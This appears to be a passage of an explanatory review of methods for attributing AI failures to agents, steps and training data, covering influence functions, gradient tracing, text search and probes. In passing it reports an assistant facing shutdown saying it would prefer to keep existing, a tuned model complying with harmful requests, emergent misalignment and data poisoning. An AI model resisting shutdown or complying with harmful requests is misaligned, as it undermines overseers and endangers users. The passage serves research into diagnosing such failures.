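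Correcting a component sometimes made a caption worse. In one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After someone corrected the list, the language model, which had rarely encountered bears in glasses, wrote about a person instead. A counterfactual test on that picture would suggest that the detector's error had helped.

### Which agent failed, and at which step?

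Some products divide a task among several agents, such as one that plans, one that searches the web and one that checks the answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs of 127 such systems. A language model is given the log of a run and must identify which agent made the decisive error and at which step.

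In one study, an error counted as decisive if the run would have succeeded had that step been replaced with a correct action and the later steps allowed to adjust. If there were several such errors, the earliest counted. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

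In 2025 the best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs but the right step in only 14.2 percent. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models. Short runs have about nine steps and long ones about 29:

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
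| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

This is a large improvement in about a year and a half, but the test is small. All the newer models' scores on long runs are multiples of 1/28, so Opus 4.8 probably found the step in just one more run than Opus 5.

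More complete logs also help. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that the missing inputs make at least 21 percent of its cases impossible to judge reliably. They recorded 220 failures with the agents' inputs, instructions and tool results. An agent that searched these fuller logs named the right step in 30 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent from outputs alone. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the figure to 33 percent.

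The two benchmarks can have different correct answers for the same failure. Suppose the shop's search agent invents a 60-day return period at step 3, and a checking agent approves it at step 5. Under the Who&When definition, step 3 is to blame, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the run could still be saved until the checking agent missed the error.

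Labels are more certain when researchers cause the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models find nearly all of the errors in runs by a single agent, so it tests only on runs with several agents. Inserted errors may be easier to notice than those agents make on their own.

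### Judging a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. It simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent might have to find the current compensation policy among outdated ones and calculate a refund. After a failed run, a second model chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue.

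The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the program also replays the original action as a placebo. It runs each version five times:

```
causal repair = success rate with the new action
                − success rate with the original action
```

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and in one of five with the original, the score is 60 percentage points.

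Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 current models, averaging 51.3 points on 62 failures. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that always blaming the last step gives the labelled answer in 67 to 96 percent of cases on existing benchmarks. That shortcut doesn't work on their test, where forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

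A high score shows that a model can find a good place to intervene, which may not be where the failure began. If an agent opened an old policy at step 6, telling it to open the current one at step 40 might still save the run. The method also needs an exact copy of the earlier state, which is easy to get in a simulated shop. In a real shop, the stock and policies may have changed by the time somebody complains.

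A failed run may also contain several steps that would each rescue it if corrected, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit among interacting steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory. For each suspect step, it averages the improvement from correcting that step over the possible orders in which the steps could be corrected.

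Suppose the shop's assistant answers correctly in 70 percent of conversations. Replacing the old policy document raises this to 90 percent, removing "avoid saying no" raises it to 75 percent, and doing both raises it to 100 percent:

| Order of corrections | Gain from the document | Gain from the prompt line |
|---|---|---|
| Document first | 20 points | 10 points |
| Prompt line first | 25 points | 5 points |
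| **Average (Shapley value)** | **22.5 points** | **7.5 points** |

The two values add up to the full 30 points. Calculating them exactly takes four sets of test conversations for two suspects and 1,024 for ten, so with many suspects researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of the possible orders. *Causal Agent Replay* checks its estimates only against artificial examples with known answers.

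## How can a model's behaviour be traced to training examples?

Researchers trace a model's behaviour to its training data in two main ways. They estimate how the behaviour would have differed without a particular training example, or they search the data for text that resembles the model's answer.

To estimate which training examples influenced a failure, an investigator first has to turn the user's complaint, such as "It said yes, I had 60 days", into a number that depends on the model's weights. Bug localization doesn't need this step, because a bug report can serve as a search query as written. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), the number must be differentiable, which roughly means that a tiny change in the weights has a proportionally tiny effect on it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) adds that the best choice of number depends on the problem.

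### Two measurements of one complaint

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) measured the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the customer asks about the jacket and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, then "60" 0.2, then "days" 0.9, the answer "Yes, 60 days" has a probability of 0.09 (ignoring the comma). The natural logarithm of 0.09 is −2.41. Researchers use logarithms because the probability of a long answer is extremely small.

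The shop could also measure a tendency over many prompts. It might write 200 questions about returning sale items and compare how likely the model is to begin with "Yes" or "No":

```
f1 = log p("Yes, 60 days" | the customer's question)

f2 = average over 200 questions about sale items of
     log p("Yes" | question) − log p("No" | question)
```

The two measurements could lead to different training examples. Text about 60-day return periods, including the shop's old returns page, would probably raise f1. The number 60 is not part of f2, which would be more sensitive to training conversations in which a question about returns gets a cheerful yes.

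The choice of questions also affects which training examples score highly. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example can score highly because it shares a feature with the query that merely occurs alongside the feature of interest. If all 200 questions are about jackets, pages about jackets may score highly whatever their returns policy is.

The share of answers that promise a refund, as judged by a person or another model, would be the most natural measurement, but it isn't differentiable, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it exactly the same. Researchers therefore use a differentiable substitute, which can be a poor match. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studied how a small Llama model refuses harmful requests. A language model judged that it refused about 63 percent of them. The differentiable measure was the log-probability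 of the words "I can't", which was very low even for requests that the model refused. In one experiment, the cut-off that best separated refusals from other answers was a predicted log-probability of about −28, or a probability of less than one in a trillion. One possible reason is that the model mostly refused in other words. A training example that makes "I can't" more likely might therefore have little effect on how often the model refuses.

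### The effect of leaving out one example

Once the investigator has chosen a measurement f, the effect of a training example z is:

```
effect of z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)
```

This is a counterfactual test on a single training example. If f is the log-probability of the 60-day answer, a negative effect means the answer would have been less likely without z. Measuring the effect directly for every example would require retraining the model once per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead estimates the effect from the trained model, using a technique statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

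The technique relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts an example. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as low as possible. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian measures the curvature of the loss. It is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. If the average loss is a valley with the trained model at the bottom, removing an example moves the bottom. It moves less in a narrow, steep valley than in a wide, shallow one, because the other examples hold the weights in place.

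The derivation starts from the average loss R over n training examples. Each example counts for 1/n of the average, so removing z is the same as changing its share by ε = −1/n. At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, both before the change and after it:

```
before:  ∇R(θ) = 0
after:   ∇R(θ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0
```

Here θ stands for the trained weights, Δ for the shift in them, L for the loss on one example and ∇ for a gradient. When the shift is small, the gradient of R changes by about H × Δ, where H is the Hessian of R. The gradient of the loss on z hardly changes. This gives:

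```
H Δ + ε ∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0
Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)
```

Multiplying by H⁻¹ undoes multiplication by H. The last step is to set ε to −1/n and convert the shift in the weights into a change in f, using the gradient of f:

```
effect of z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)
```

The dot means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding up the results.

### A model with one weight

A simple example is a model whose single weight, θ, is its prediction. The training data are the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the loss on a number x is (θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data, so the trained model predicts 3. A user complains that this is too high.

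The measurement f is the prediction itself, so its gradient is 1. The gradient of the loss on x is 2(θ − x), which is −12 when x is 9 and 4 when x is 1. The Hessian is 2. Removing the 9 should change the prediction by about 1/4 × (−12) / 2, or −1.5, and removing a 1 should change it by about 1/4 × 4 / 2, or 0.5.

| Removed | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 | −1.5 | −2 (from 3 to 1) |
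| One of the 1s | +0.5 | +0.67 (from 3 to 3.67) |
| All three 1s | +1.5 | +6 (from 3 to 9) |

The formula correctly picks out the 9. It underestimates the changes because it uses the curvature of all four examples, although only three remain after one is removed. The true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, or 4/3 times here. With a million numbers, the difference would be negligible.

The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to estimate. Adding the three estimates for the 1s gives only a quarter of the true change. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain that removing a group can change a model so much that this kind of estimate becomes inaccurate, and they propose a correction. The shop would have this problem if it wanted to know the effect of leaving out every page from a rival's website.

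An example with a high score isn't necessarily wrong, either. The 9 might be a correct measurement. Koh and Liang give a more realistic case, using records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. A model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many other children. When Koh and Liang calculated influences on one of these errors, the four remaining children scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next highest-scoring patients.

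All four records were correct. The problem was that 20 others were missing, and a method that ranks existing examples can't list missing ones. An investigator would have to notice that the four top-ranked records were all for children and infer that others were missing.

The derivation also assumes that training ended at the single lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches such a point, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. They therefore interpret the estimate more narrowly, as how the finished model would change if z counted slightly more or less in training while the model's weights and other predictions stayed close to what they are now. They expect the estimate to miss some changes that happen during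 training, such as a large reorganisation of what the model has learned.

### Making the estimate affordable

A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion weights. An investigator can save some work by multiplying H⁻¹ by the gradient of f once per complaint and reusing the result for every training example. But the investigator still has to compute a gradient for each training example. Doing this for the entire pretraining data would take as much computation as pretraining, and a simple implementation would have to repeat it for every complaint.

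TracIn avoids the Hessian by asking a different question. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that training moves the weights a small step each time it uses an example. That step also changes the loss on the answer under investigation. TracIn estimates these changes at saved checkpoints and adds them up:

```
score of z = sum over checkpoints of
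             step size × ∇L(z) · ∇L(answer under investigation)
```

Examples that lowered the loss on the answer get positive scores, and Pruthi and colleagues call them proponents. Those that raised it are opponents.

The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Suppose the one-weight model started training at 0, with a step size of 0.1 and checkpoints at 0, 2 and 3. At those checkpoints, a step on the 9 would raise the prediction by 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2. A step on a 1 would raise it by 0.2 at the first checkpoint but lower it by 0.2 and 0.4 at the others. Pruthi and colleagues saw a similar effect when using TracIn to find mislabelled pictures. They found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned to recognise them at different times. The last checkpoint can be a poor choice because the gradients are often small by then.

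TracIn has an advantage when the data contain duplicates, because it can attribute some of the model's answer to each copy. If fifty websites had copied the shop's old returns page, leaving out one copy would change almost nothing, even if the fifty together explained the 60-day answer.

TRAK shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. In a model with 300 million weights, each gradient has 300 million entries and takes up 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. TRAK can reduce this to, for example, 4,096 entries, or 16 kilobytes. With high probability, the dot products between gradients stay nearly the same. TRAK also assumes that the model's output changes in proportion to small changes in its weights, which turns the problem into logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model with a well-known leave-one-out formula. The curvature table then needs only 4,096 rows.

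TRAK averages its scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently because of random choices during training, and no training example can explain such a difference. Training several chatbots to investigate one complaint would be far too expensive, but Park and colleagues say that investigators can use checkpoints from a single run instead.

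Grosse and colleagues kept the Hessian but approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, so each layer has its own, smaller curvature table. It builds each table from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the curvature's strength in each direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about three million. Engineers need to fit EK-FAC only once per model.

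The remaining problem is the amount of computation needed for the training gradients, which Grosse and colleagues reduced in two ways. First, they chose 10,000 candidates per query with a variant of TF-IDF, the word weighting that ranks source files in bug localization. This takes little computation but can exclude text that influenced the answer without sharing its words. Second, they compressed the gradients of many queries and kept them in memory, so that one pass through the training text serves all the queries. A company with hundreds of complaints could use this method to trace them together.

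The unfiltered search found text that a word search would probably have missed. In one query, an assistant about to be shut down replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, wants the human crew to stay.

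However, training text had a significant estimated influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A page that gives "60 days" before it mentions sale jackets might therefore get a score near zero for the jacket complaint.

These calculations covered only pretraining, but the assistant that wrote the reply had also been fine-tuned. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning raises further problems, because the model generates the responses it is trained on.

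DABGO, a method from 2026, works in the opposite direction. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, assume that if a training example strongly influenced an answer, then training on the answer will strongly affect how well the model predicts that example. They make two copies of the model and train one for ten steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. They then run both copies on the training data:

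```
score of z = | loss on z in the "more likely" copy
             − loss on z in the "less likely" copy |
```

DABGO needs no gradients for the training examples, which saves memory and computation, but it still has to run two models over every candidate example. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model on text takes a third of the computation of training on it, so searching the full pretraining data would take about two thirds as much computation as pretraining. Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO only on small models, with at most 230 million tokens of training text. DABGO's score is an absolute value, so an example that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

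Developers usually remove or reweight whole datasets, so they often don't need to find the individual example responsible for a behaviour. *DebugLM* (2026) tags each data source and trains the model to associate its behaviour with these tags. The tags have to be added during training, so this method can't help with a model already trained without them.

### Searching the training data for the model's words

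Text search takes far less computation, and it developed directly from software link recovery. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all the training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in an average of 4.5 seconds per answer.

The tool first finds every passage in the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data, and drops any that is part of a longer match. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 passages. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and uses BM25 to rank them by how many important words they share with the prompt and the answer.

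The search is fast because its index works like a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program goes to where the phrase would belong in the list and checks the entries on either side. Doubling the training data would make this lookup only slightly slower.

OLMoTrace uses the model's answer as its search query, whereas bug localization uses the user's complaint. Searching with the answer avoids the mismatch between the customer's vocabulary and that of the training data, but the shop would need the exact answer from its logs. The tool can also miss the relevant document when a phrase is common, because it picks ten places at random if a passage occurs in more than ten. If "you have 60 days to return" occurred 50,000 times, the old returns page would have a one in 5,000 chance of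 being picked.

Small changes in wording can also break up a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed item. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names split the text into short pieces that also occurred in many other documents, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

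Embeddings can find text that is similar in meaning but worded differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses them to retrieve training passages that resemble a model's output, because the model was too large for calculating H⁻¹ to be practical. It describes the result as a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about OLMoTrace. A document may contain the model's exact words without having affected the answer, for example because thousands of other pages contain them too.

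Attribution methods often disagree about which training examples matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings or shared words. Agreement between these four groups was low and depended on the task. An investigator who changes method may therefore get a different list of suspect examples for the same reported failure.

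### Starting from a user's complaint

Rain is the method closest to starting from a user's report. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to handle complaints about charts and tables that depend on a model's predictions.

The paper's main example is a marketing company that predicts which shoppers will churn, or stop buying from a client's online shop. The company collects its training data from its clients' websites. If a client adds a step to its checkout, the collected data may contain systematic errors, and the retrained model may predict too little churn. The client sees a sudden drop in a chart and complains. The chart shows only totals, so the client can't tell which shoppers' predictions were wrong.

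In Rain, a user can complain that a figure should be higher, lower or equal to a given value, or that a row in a table should not exist. Rain then looks for the smallest set of training records whose deletion would resolve the complaint. Trying every subset of the n training records would mean retraining the model up to 2ⁿ times, so Rain uses influence functions instead.

It first has to make the complaint differentiable. Suppose the model gives three shoppers churn probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.4. Only one is above 0.5, so the chart shows 1, but the client says it should show 3. Rain adds up the probabilities instead of counting the predictions, and squares the difference from the client's figure:

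```
complaint = (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.4 − 3)² = 1.56
```

An influence function estimates which training records, if deleted, would lower this number most. In the experiments, Rain deleted the top ten records, retrained the model and repeated the process.

Wu and colleagues also tried guessing which predictions were wrong and then tracing those to training records. This worked badly when several guesses fitted the complaint. If the chart should have shown 2, the model could have missed either of the other two shoppers, and a wrong guess could lead to the wrong training records.

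The researchers tested Rain by putting wrong labels into the training data. In one experiment, they labelled a tenth of the handwritten 1s as 7s. Rain ranked the wrong labels almost perfectly after a single complaint about the total number of 1s. When the researchers instead made more than 200 complaints about individual misread digits, the ranking scored only 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Rain still worked fairly well when the user's total was too high or too low, provided it was on the same side of the chart's figure as the true total.

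Combining complaints could help too. Wu and colleagues falsely labelled some men in their forties in census data as high earners. A complaint about the average for men and another about the average for people in their forties worked better together than either alone, because only men in their forties counted towards both averages.

Rain did much worse on some data. In one test, the researchers labelled every training email containing "http" as spam. Most of those emails were already spam, so only about 3 percent of all labels became wrong, and Rain scored just 0.12. Most of the experiments used simple linear models that sort things into categories.

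In the jacket case, a similar complaint would be that the number of refund promises in 200 conversations about sale items should be zero. But a chatbot's answer is free text, so somebody would first have to find a probability that could replace each yes-or-no judgement of whether it promises a refund. Rain also assumes that the fault is in the training data, which the shop can't assume.

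## Do attribution methods find the training data behind real failures?

Attribution methods sometimes find the training data behind a failure. In the clearest case, researchers traced an unwanted behaviour to a set of training examples, retrained the model without them and saw the behaviour fall by 63 percent. In another study, removing the examples the methods identified usually worked no better than removing random ones. Both teams started from many examples of the behaviour, whereas a complaint like the one about the sale jacket provides only one.

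### How researchers check an attribution

In the most direct check, a counterfactual test, researchers retrain the model without the suspected examples and measure the behaviour again. They also need a control that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen examples, because any retraining changes a model somewhat.

Researchers can use the linear datamodeling score to judge a method's scores across a whole dataset. They train many models, each on a different random part of the data, and measure the behaviour in each one. They then predict each result by adding up the attribution method's scores for the examples in that part. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and results. It is 1 if the predictions put the models in the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than guesses. Adding up scores works badly when examples can substitute for one another,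 as fifty copies of the shop's old returns page could.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even this score takes hundreds of training runs, so nobody can calculate it for a large model. Researchers can instead plant a known cause in the training data and see whether the method finds it, which takes less computation. They can also train the finished model for one more step on a suspected passage and see whether the answer becomes more likely.

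### Stating a fact and changing an answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used that last check on an unusually large scale. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text, and searched the whole collection for the sources of 5,415 facts. A typical prompt was "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the answer "USA".

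"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares two kinds of text search, BM25 and an embedding model called Gecko, with a new gradient method, TrackStar. Like TRAK, TrackStar uses random projection to reduce each gradient to fewer numbers. It then rescales all the gradients to the same length, because long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise take up too many of the top results.

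The researchers measured whether the top ten passages included one that stated the fact, and how much an extra training step on each of the ten raised the probability of the correct answer. The mean reciprocal rank in this table is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average change in the answer's probability |
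|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without rescaling or curvature correction | 1.5% | 0.003 | +0.04% |

BM25 text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model's answer about 2.5 times as much. In a related test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect (+0.90 percent) than even the sentences labelled as stating the fact (+0.52 percent).

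One reason is that models often answer by association. Asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". The passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. It doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it may have strengthened the model's association between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia.

The same thing happens with wrong answers. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of them and found a passage stating the model's answer for only 28.5 percent. Many of those answers weren't really wrong. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor, while the dataset listed "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. Someone tracing the jacket complaint might likewise find pages about other shops but none that gives this shop's customers 60 days, and the pages about other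 shops could be the real explanation.

An extra training step shows how a passage affects the model when it trains on that passage again. The passage may have had a different effect during pretraining, especially if it states a common fact that the model learned early. Chang and colleagues could not afford to retrain the model without the passages.

Jiao and colleagues later did retrain, on a smaller scale, and got a similar result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,708 examples, including ten that supported each of 285 facts. BM25 ranked 86.6 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient method, ranked only 3.6 percent there. Yet the model got fewer facts right when retrained without LESS's top ten examples (29.3 percent) than without BM25's (39.3 percent).

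Gradient methods may not always have the advantage. Berdoz and colleagues tested TrackStar on a small model trained on Wikipedia text. One training step on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the probability of a sentence by 8.9 percent, about the same as ten random passages (8.8 percent). BM25's passages changed it by 57.0 percent, and passages from the researchers' own method, DABGO, changed it by 77.7 percent. These figures include both increases and decreases, and the researchers left out one of TrackStar's corrections. They also traced sentences the model had written, which probably shared a lot of wording with its training text.

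### Recovering a planted cause

Text search has an advantage when the source and the answer share words. To reduce this advantage, Jiao and colleagues planted false facts in the training data. They chose 20 entities that appeared as answers and replaced half of the occurrences of each with a different entity, for example "Microsoft" with "Google". They then selected test questions for which the model gave the planted answer in all five attempts. For each attribution method, they removed the ten highest-ranked examples per entity and retrained the model.

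Llama 3.1 8B still gave the planted answer in 27.3 percent of cases after the training data selected by BM25 was removed, but in 1.0 percent when gradient similarity (the cosine between two gradients) made the selection. The other methods were between 20 and 33 percent. For a smaller model, Pythia-1B, all seven methods were between 12 and 18 percent. The comparison doesn't include removing training data at random, and retraining alone might have corrected some answers because the test used only questions that the model always got wrong.

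In another test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. They scored each method on a scale where 1 means that all the unsafe conversations came first and random ordering gets about 0.01. In a harder version, they also added between 66 and 121 conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request:

| Method, with Llama 3.1 8B under investigation | Without refusals | With refusals |
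|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods often picked the refusals, which resemble unsafe conversations in style and subject but train the opposite behavior. The refusals hardly affected WildGuard, which uses no information about the model under investigation.

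These scores also depended on starting from a good example of the failure. Jiao and colleagues gave each method reference answers from the same datasets as the planted conversations. When they used the model's own unsafe answers instead, in a test on Pythia-1B, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, which is no better than random ordering. An incident report normally includes the model's bad answer, but investigators of a real failure don't have a matching sample of the data responsible.

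Finding the planted conversations did not guarantee a safer model. For each method, the researchers removed the 30 conversations it selected and retrained the model. On one dataset, removing LESS's selections reduced the share of fully unsafe answers from 40.7 to 22.7 percent, lower than the 32.0 percent for a model never trained on the unsafe conversations. On another, removing the conversations selected by internal-state similarity raised the share from 60.0 to 74.0 percent, although that method had ranked the planted conversations almost perfectly. The tests appear to have used only 10 to 30 prompts each, so chance differences between training runs could explain both results.

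Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, planted a more concentrated cause. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as reckless financial advice, can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

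| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence function | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of changes in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of the model's internal activity) | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

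EK-FAC, which needs the most compute, found 191 more bad examples than the activity-based method but reduced the misalignment much less, so the effect depends on which bad examples remain as well as how many. The judge did best by reading each example and rating it against a description of the behaviour. That works when bad data look bad, as reckless advice does, but a judge might miss an old returns page that was accurate when it was written.

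An attacker may plant training data, which is called poisoning. In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues started from a single wrong classification of an image or a suspected piece of malware. They grouped the training examples by their effect on the model's weights and made the model unlearn one group at a time. If the wrong classification persisted, they ruled that group out and continued with the rest. Over 98 percent of the remaining examples were poison, and they included over 96 percent of all the poison. This is close to tracing from one incident, but the models were classifiers, and an attacker's examples all serve the same purpose, while the data behind an accidental failure may have much less in common.

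### Behaviour that nobody planted

The strongest evidence from an accidental failure is in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire investigated OLMo 2 7B, for which the Allen Institute published checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. After preference tuning, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, mainly when they came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

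Goodfire collected 150 such requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered. For each request, the researchers:

1. ran both responses through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the model's internal activity over each response;
2. subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer;
3. averaged these differences over all 150 requests, which gave one list of numbers, the probe.

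Each preference-tuning example is also a pair, with a preferred response and a rejected one. The researchers calculated the same kind of difference for all 378,000 pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe. In the top five pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the labels seemed to be swapped.

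They then changed the data, repeated the preference tuning and tested the new models on 120 separate prompts:

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses | 84% |

The swap keeps every prompt and response and changes only which response the training favours, so its effect points to the labels as a cause, rather than just the presence of harmful text. But removing 8 percent of the data still left more than a third of the behaviour, so the cause was spread widely. Dropping whole sources worked best, and a developer could have tried that without ranking individual pairs.

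Ranking the pairs with the probe cost about $30 in compute, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. The other two methods did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs, but the probe did best when 30,000 were removed.

Rosser and Lee tried to find the training data behind milder habits and mostly failed. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples ranked highest by a probe, a language model judge, activity-based methods or EK-FAC. Only refusals of harmful requests fell clearly more than they did when random examples were removed.

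Removing 10 percent of the data did not make "your feelings are valid" less common, whichever method was used to choose the examples. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2 percent of all the training examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling". Removing every bold marker from the training examples did not reduce bold text either. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still showed most of the seven behaviours to some degree, though not refusal.

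Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona before fine-tuning, and that almost any set of assistant conversations brings the persona out. If so, the habits come from earlier data, and removing any small group of fine-tuning examples would not prevent them. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before the later part of pretraining, which fits this explanation. Their experiment used about 1 percent of the original fine-tuning data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so full training might give different results.

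The two studies agree on refusal. Goodfire studied a failure to refuse, and refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out. Refusal may be easier to trace because developers teach it late in training, with examples written for that purpose.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that in 2025 Anthropic traced a failure of this kind in its own model, finding that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

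### From a persona to web pages

If a failure began with a persona that the model learned in pretraining, an investigator could try to trace the persona instead of the answer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this for four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, some of which people can interpret.

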